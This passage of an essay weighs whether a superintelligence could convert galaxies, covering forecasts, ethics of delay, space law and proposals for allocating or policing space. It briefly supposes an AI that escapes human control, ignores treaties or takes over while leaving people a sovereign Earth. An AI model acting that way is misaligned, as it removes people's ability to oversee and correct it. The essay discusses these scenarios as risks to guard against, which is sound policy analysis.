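These opinions change quickly. Superforecasters noticeably raised their estimates of AI's importance in nine months. The panel's median forecasts put the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026 at between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a model had passed three hours. Among the people tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, nearly everyone who changed their forecast in 2025 moved it later, and everyone who changed it in the first months of 2026 moved it earlier.

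No comparable survey of experts on cosmic expansion appears to exist. The closest is about alien life. In *Do aliens exist?*, Vickers, Taylor and McMahon report that 86.6 percent of 521 astrobiologists think at least simple life probably exists elsewhere. Their survey didn't cover whether any civilization would dismantle planets.

Some users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have tried to estimate how likely this is. will_aldred (2024) asked about a Dyson swarm, Jgalt (2020) about a self-replicating probe and Pshyeah (2018) about people living beyond Earth. The table gives users' forecasts for these and some related questions as of late 2025.

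| Question | Forecasters | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dyson swarm under construction five years after AGI | 46 | 0.3% |
| Another spacecraft farther out than Voyager 1 five years after AGI | 40 | 0.8% |
| Humanity's yearly energy use five years after AGI | 28 | 422,000 terawatt-hours |
| Launch of a self-replicating probe before 2050 | 83 | 10% |
| Sustainable human presence off Earth by 2100 | 626 | 40% |
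| Average speed of the fastest such probe, if any leave by 2200 and reach another star within 100,000 years | 9 | 0.12c |

The energy forecast is about two and a half times what humanity uses now. If today's energy industry doubled in size every month, it would reach that level in about six weeks, so these forecasters didn't expect growth anywhere near Binder's rate. Their answers about AGI don't directly contradict Cotra, because her starships come after a vast population of superhuman AIs, which might take longer than five years to appear.

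These numbers are all weak evidence, because the forecasters chose to take part and most won't learn for decades whether they were right. Four people also answered a version of the speed question that allowed only speeds faster than light, and their median answer was 193 times the speed of light.

### What kind of evidence each step has

Forecasts of AGI cover only part of the first step towards a converted universe, which is building superintelligence. This step has the best evidence of any, because researchers can measure AI systems every month and watch them improve. But nobody has measured a system that far exceeds the best people at practically everything, so predicting superintelligence still means extrapolating from this trend.

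The evidence on AI control of industry is mostly economic. Companies have strong reasons to automate, and they already do so where it is profitable. The number of people needed for the remaining work is unknown, and Cotra's count of them would be more informative than another general forecast.

Living things show that self-copying is physically possible, but self-copying factories exist only as partial designs. Better evidence on this step could come fairly soon, since an experiment could start on Earth with a factory that makes most of its own parts.

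The equations for interstellar flight are reliable, but they have hardly been tested in practice. According to Physics World's *Ad astra to the stars*, present spacecraft travel at about 0.005 percent of the speed of light, and at that speed would take about 80,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist who spoke at TEDxBoston in July 2026, thinks people will soon be able to design self-replicating probes that travel near light speed, according to Centrum.cz's *Renomovaný fyzik předpověděl, kam se dostane za 10 let svět*. He may be right, but a design would not show that electronics can survive the trip.

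The evidence for lasting expansionist goals is the weakest, because it consists almost entirely of arguments about what an AI would find useful. Other arguments point the opposite way. According to Centauri Dreams, the physicist Frank Wilczek suggests that the most advanced AI might work best where it is cold and dark, stay small because light is slow, and mainly want to be left alone. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes the astronomer Ronald Bracewell's idea that a civilisation would send probes if the journey took only a small part of its expected lifetime. No experiment on existing AI tests plans that long.

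The steps are not independent, so a forecaster should estimate each one assuming the earlier ones have happened. If someone gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance and each of the four later steps a 70 percent chance, the whole sequence has about a 19 percent chance. Lowering only the chance of lasting expansionist goals, from 70 percent to 5 percent, reduces the total to about 1.4 percent. There is little evidence yet that would make either estimate unreasonable.

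## What would be at stake, and would haste matter?

Even a small chance that someone will convert whole galaxies could matter a great deal if those galaxies could support enough people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people the Virgo Supercluster, our own neighbourhood of galaxies, could support. Bostrom assumes that the supercluster contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that simulating a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He uses Bradbury's estimate that computers around one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. The supercluster could then run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> fewer for each second.

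The total is much lower if only biological people count. With ten billion of them around each star, a second's delay means over 10<sup>13</sup> fewer lives. Which figure is relevant depends on whether simulated minds would have experiences, and nobody knows. In both cases, the lost lives are those of people who never come to exist because starlight escapes unused.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who judge actions by how much total wellbeing they produce, should put safety before speed, even though these numbers seem to give them a reason to hurry. A delay loses a little of the future, while extinction, or any other disaster that permanently prevents expansion, loses nearly all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

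Newer figures support this. Ten million years of delay would put about 0.2 percent of the affectable universe's volume out of reach. Over the same period, a star like the Sun would burn about 0.1 percent of its fuel. Together these losses are less than a third as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything. A delay would have to last about 35 million years for these losses to reach 1 percent.

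But waiting only helps if it makes people safer. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers had a combined 0.1 percent chance each year of ending civilisation for good, a century of waiting would lower the chance of survival by almost 10 percentage points. Over the same century, the expansion of space would put only about one part in 55 million of the reachable universe out of reach. A utilitarian may therefore have good reason to keep a pause short, but almost entirely because of dangers on Earth rather than lost galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a proposed agreement between the US and China to slow AI development, makes a similar argument. The danger from AI falls while people work on making it safe, but the other dangers add up, which suggests a delay of decades rather than centuries.

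### What the computers would be for

Bostrom's count assumes that the future lives would be worth living. A superintelligence could use the same matter for something worthless or terrible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the examples of paperclips and simulations in which an AI tortures its enemies. The value of an early start depends on whether it leads to good lives or to outcomes like these.

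| What fills the converted matter | Example | Effect of starting ten million years later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | Paperclips, or digits of pi | No loss |
| Flourishing minds | People, or AIs that live well on their own terms | About 0.2% less reachable space for them |
| Suffering minds | Simulated torture | About 0.2% less reachable space for it |

If suffering counts as heavily as flourishing, replacing a 1 percent chance of a universe full of suffering with a 1 percent chance of a flourishing one is worth twice as much as replacing a 1 percent chance of an empty universe. Many people think suffering counts for more, which would make the difference larger. An AI that only computed pi might also do harm by keeping out other civilisations that would have used the space better.

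Some outcomes fall in between. Forethought suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a sovereign society on Earth and keep everything outside the solar system for itself. If the AI's own civilisation flourished, a utilitarian might consider this a good result, although people would have lost control of almost everything. Forethought also expects nearly all future minds to be digital. If so, laws that let people own such minds could affect most of the lives ever lived, even if no AI took over.

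### Whose lives count?

Many people don't think that failing to create someone harms anybody. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how well life goes for people who exist now or will exist in any case. Bostrom, who also considered this view, wrote when about six billion people were alive. Extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each of their lives, which is terrible but comparable to the toll of poverty and disease. People alive today would have far more to lose if they had even a 1 percent chance of surviving to enjoy a settled universe, perhaps for billions of years. They could miss it by dying of old age as well as through a catastrophe.

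About 60 million people, or 0.7 percent of the population, die each year. If a superintelligence would give everyone then alive an extremely long life, each year of delay would exclude that 0.7 percent. A one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify about 16 months of delay instead of 35 million years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses more detailed models and finds that existing people should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that the best plan is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such arguments for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a note to the online version of his paper, Bostrom stresses that it leaves out other important factors, including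 the impersonal view that reducing extinction risk comes first. The surgery comparison is also imperfect because AI developers would be choosing for eight billion people who, unlike a surgical patient, have not consented, and many of whom are young enough to wait several decades for better odds.

Very small probabilities are a problem for the utilitarian side. A donation with a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>38</sup> future lives would save 10<sup>18</sup> on average, so it would seem better than saving everyone alive today for certain. Few people accept that. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. But any threshold is arbitrary, and a billion people might each do nothing because their own chance of helping fell below it, even if they could make a real difference together. Monton's proposal is a good defence against schemes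 with minuscule odds, but it has little bearing on a government or an AI company whose precautions might have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster.

### Reasons to leave the planets alone

Some people would object to turning the planets into computers, even if it made billions of minds happy, because they value the planets as they are. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) calls this view "conservationist" and finds that it dominates the rules for protecting other worlds. The paper argues for a "constructivist" approach instead, now that people are more than occasional visitors to space.

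That may be a good argument for bases and mines, but it doesn't justify removing a whole planet. Mercury's rocks record more than four billion years of history, and nobody could put them back. An AI with access to galaxies could also spare the solar system by giving up only one star out of at least 10<sup>18</sup>. It is harder to say how many other star systems should stay as nature reserves, and Forethought raises the question without answering it.

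In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlers scattered through space would evolve into species with different bodies, minds and ideologies. No government could police them across such distances, and none of them could be sure that the others were peaceful, so each would have a reason to strike first. Torres concludes that people should put off colonising space for as long as possible. Deudney also warns that anyone able to steer asteroids away from Earth could steer them towards it.

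Torres's argument assumes many independent societies, so it applies less to a single superintelligence that keeps its copies loyal. Even a utilitarian could accept a long wait, because waiting a million years would reduce the total by only about 0.03 percent. Never expanding would lose nearly all of it, so anyone making a utilitarian case for permanent restraint has to show that expansion would probably do more harm than good.

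### Norms from elsewhere

Civilisations elsewhere might also have a stake in what an AI from Earth does. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", whoever has the most influence over the universe as a whole. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the people running our world if it is a simulation. Astronomers' failure to find any sign of a host doesn't rule one out, because space may be infinite and the host may be too far away for them to see. Bostrom argues that if the host's members share rules for getting along, people should build a superintelligence that respects those rules and is therefore a good cosmic citizen.

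Such a host could have influence even where it can't send a signal. Suppose a distant superintelligence controls something our AI cares about, such as the treatment of minds like ours. It could predict how our AI behaves and treat those minds better if it expects cooperation. Our AI could work this out and would then have a reason to cooperate. Bostrom also gives a moral reason to cooperate. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger should respect that, even if he is strong enough to shut it.

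A good cosmic citizen might use only some of the matter within its reach for its own purposes. Bostrom thinks this would suit human values fairly well, because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100. But the host might also dislike any delay that raised the chance that nobody here ever builds a superintelligence. Bostrom worries more about a six-month worldwide ban, which governments might keep extending, than about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures.

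*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand and whether very different minds come to think alike. Even if the host exists, nobody knows its rules, which might require leaving planets alone. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out the rules, and suggests keeping resources available until then. This advice is sensible even if there is no cosmic host, and it is a reason not to convert everything quickly.

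### Who would own Mercury?

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in October 1967. According to UNOOSA, the United Nations space office, the treaty lets all states explore and use space, requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries, and forbids them to claim any part of it as national territory. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

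The Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly forbid anyone to take material away. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies. On that reading, a company could dismantle Mercury and own all the material, even though it could never own the planet itself. The treaty also promises free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which would mean little once someone had taken the body apart. No court has decided such a case, and Forethought considers it unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty. Any state can withdraw with a year's notice, and an AI that had escaped human control would have no reason to obey the treaty.

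Forethought therefore thinks it reasonably likely that space will go to whoever grabs it first, a rule it calls "seizers keepers". A country or company that captured much of the Sun's output could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suspects the contest would end before then, because one side could grow enough on Earth to dominate the rest. Heat limits growth on Earth to perhaps 500 times today's energy use, but a 500-fold lead would probably be enough. If the commenter is right, rules about space would come too late unless countries agreed on them before anyone pulled ahead.

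### Sharing, selling or waiting

The simplest proposals would postpone all claims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests allowing missions beyond the solar system only with broad international agreement. Forethought adds that a ban could start automatically, for example once the space economy reached 1 percent of Earth's. It could also expire unless governments renewed it. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. A ban of that length on leaving the solar system would put only about 70 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach.

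80,000 Hours' *Space governance* objects that long delays may need more cooperation than countries can manage, since companies want profits and governments fear a rival will dominate space. Forethought replies that a guaranteed 80 percent of an enormous prize is worth much more to a country than an 80 percent chance of all of it. That is a good reason for countries to sign an agreement, but someone would still have to enforce it, even against probes as small and easy to launch as Ivliev's.

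Other proposals would divide up the universe in advance. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in July 2026, ends with people receiving claims to space, which they can sell. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group moved its discussion of galaxy auctions out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were shared equally, each person would get about two and a half. If buyers instead spent all the world's assets, very roughly $500 trillion, on them, each galaxy would cost $25,000, and someone with $100 billion could buy four million.

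*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that such sales would make today's inequality permanent. Extra mansions soon stop being useful, but a person with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply to a few buyers. It proposes banning people from selling their shares of space, although a ban would also prevent trades that benefit both sides.

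The same essay suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light-years now and holding a new contest for each further shell of that thickness. The affectable universe has about 16.5 million such shells, and the outermost fifth of them contain half its volume, so most decisions would wait for a very long time. A commenter pointed out that people could win later contests by copying themselves. The author would count all the copies as one person, but the copies might want very different things after a million years apart.

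*On owning galaxies* rejects the whole discussion, arguing that people who expect property rights to survive superintelligence lack imagination. A reply accepts that nobody would own anything if the AI were hostile. But an AI might instead follow its developer's instructions, much as today's models do, and those instructions might protect existing property. All these proposals need an AI that keeps to human agreements, so ensuring that it does is more urgent than designing the auction.

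Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence to enforce the rules, strong enough to overrule the colony the probe founds. It would stop the colonists from seizing others' property, creating suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. The superintelligence could also enforce contracts between galaxies, where cheating might otherwise go unnoticed for millions of years.

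This would answer much of Torres's worry about settlers nobody can police, but it would require extensive surveillance, and a mistake in the rules could last forever. Legitimate authorities could update the guards, but updates would take millions of years to reach other galaxies and would never reach the most distant ones. The proposers say they would probably oppose their own plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only those few rules. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for any AI, which is a reason not to launch the probes until someone can.
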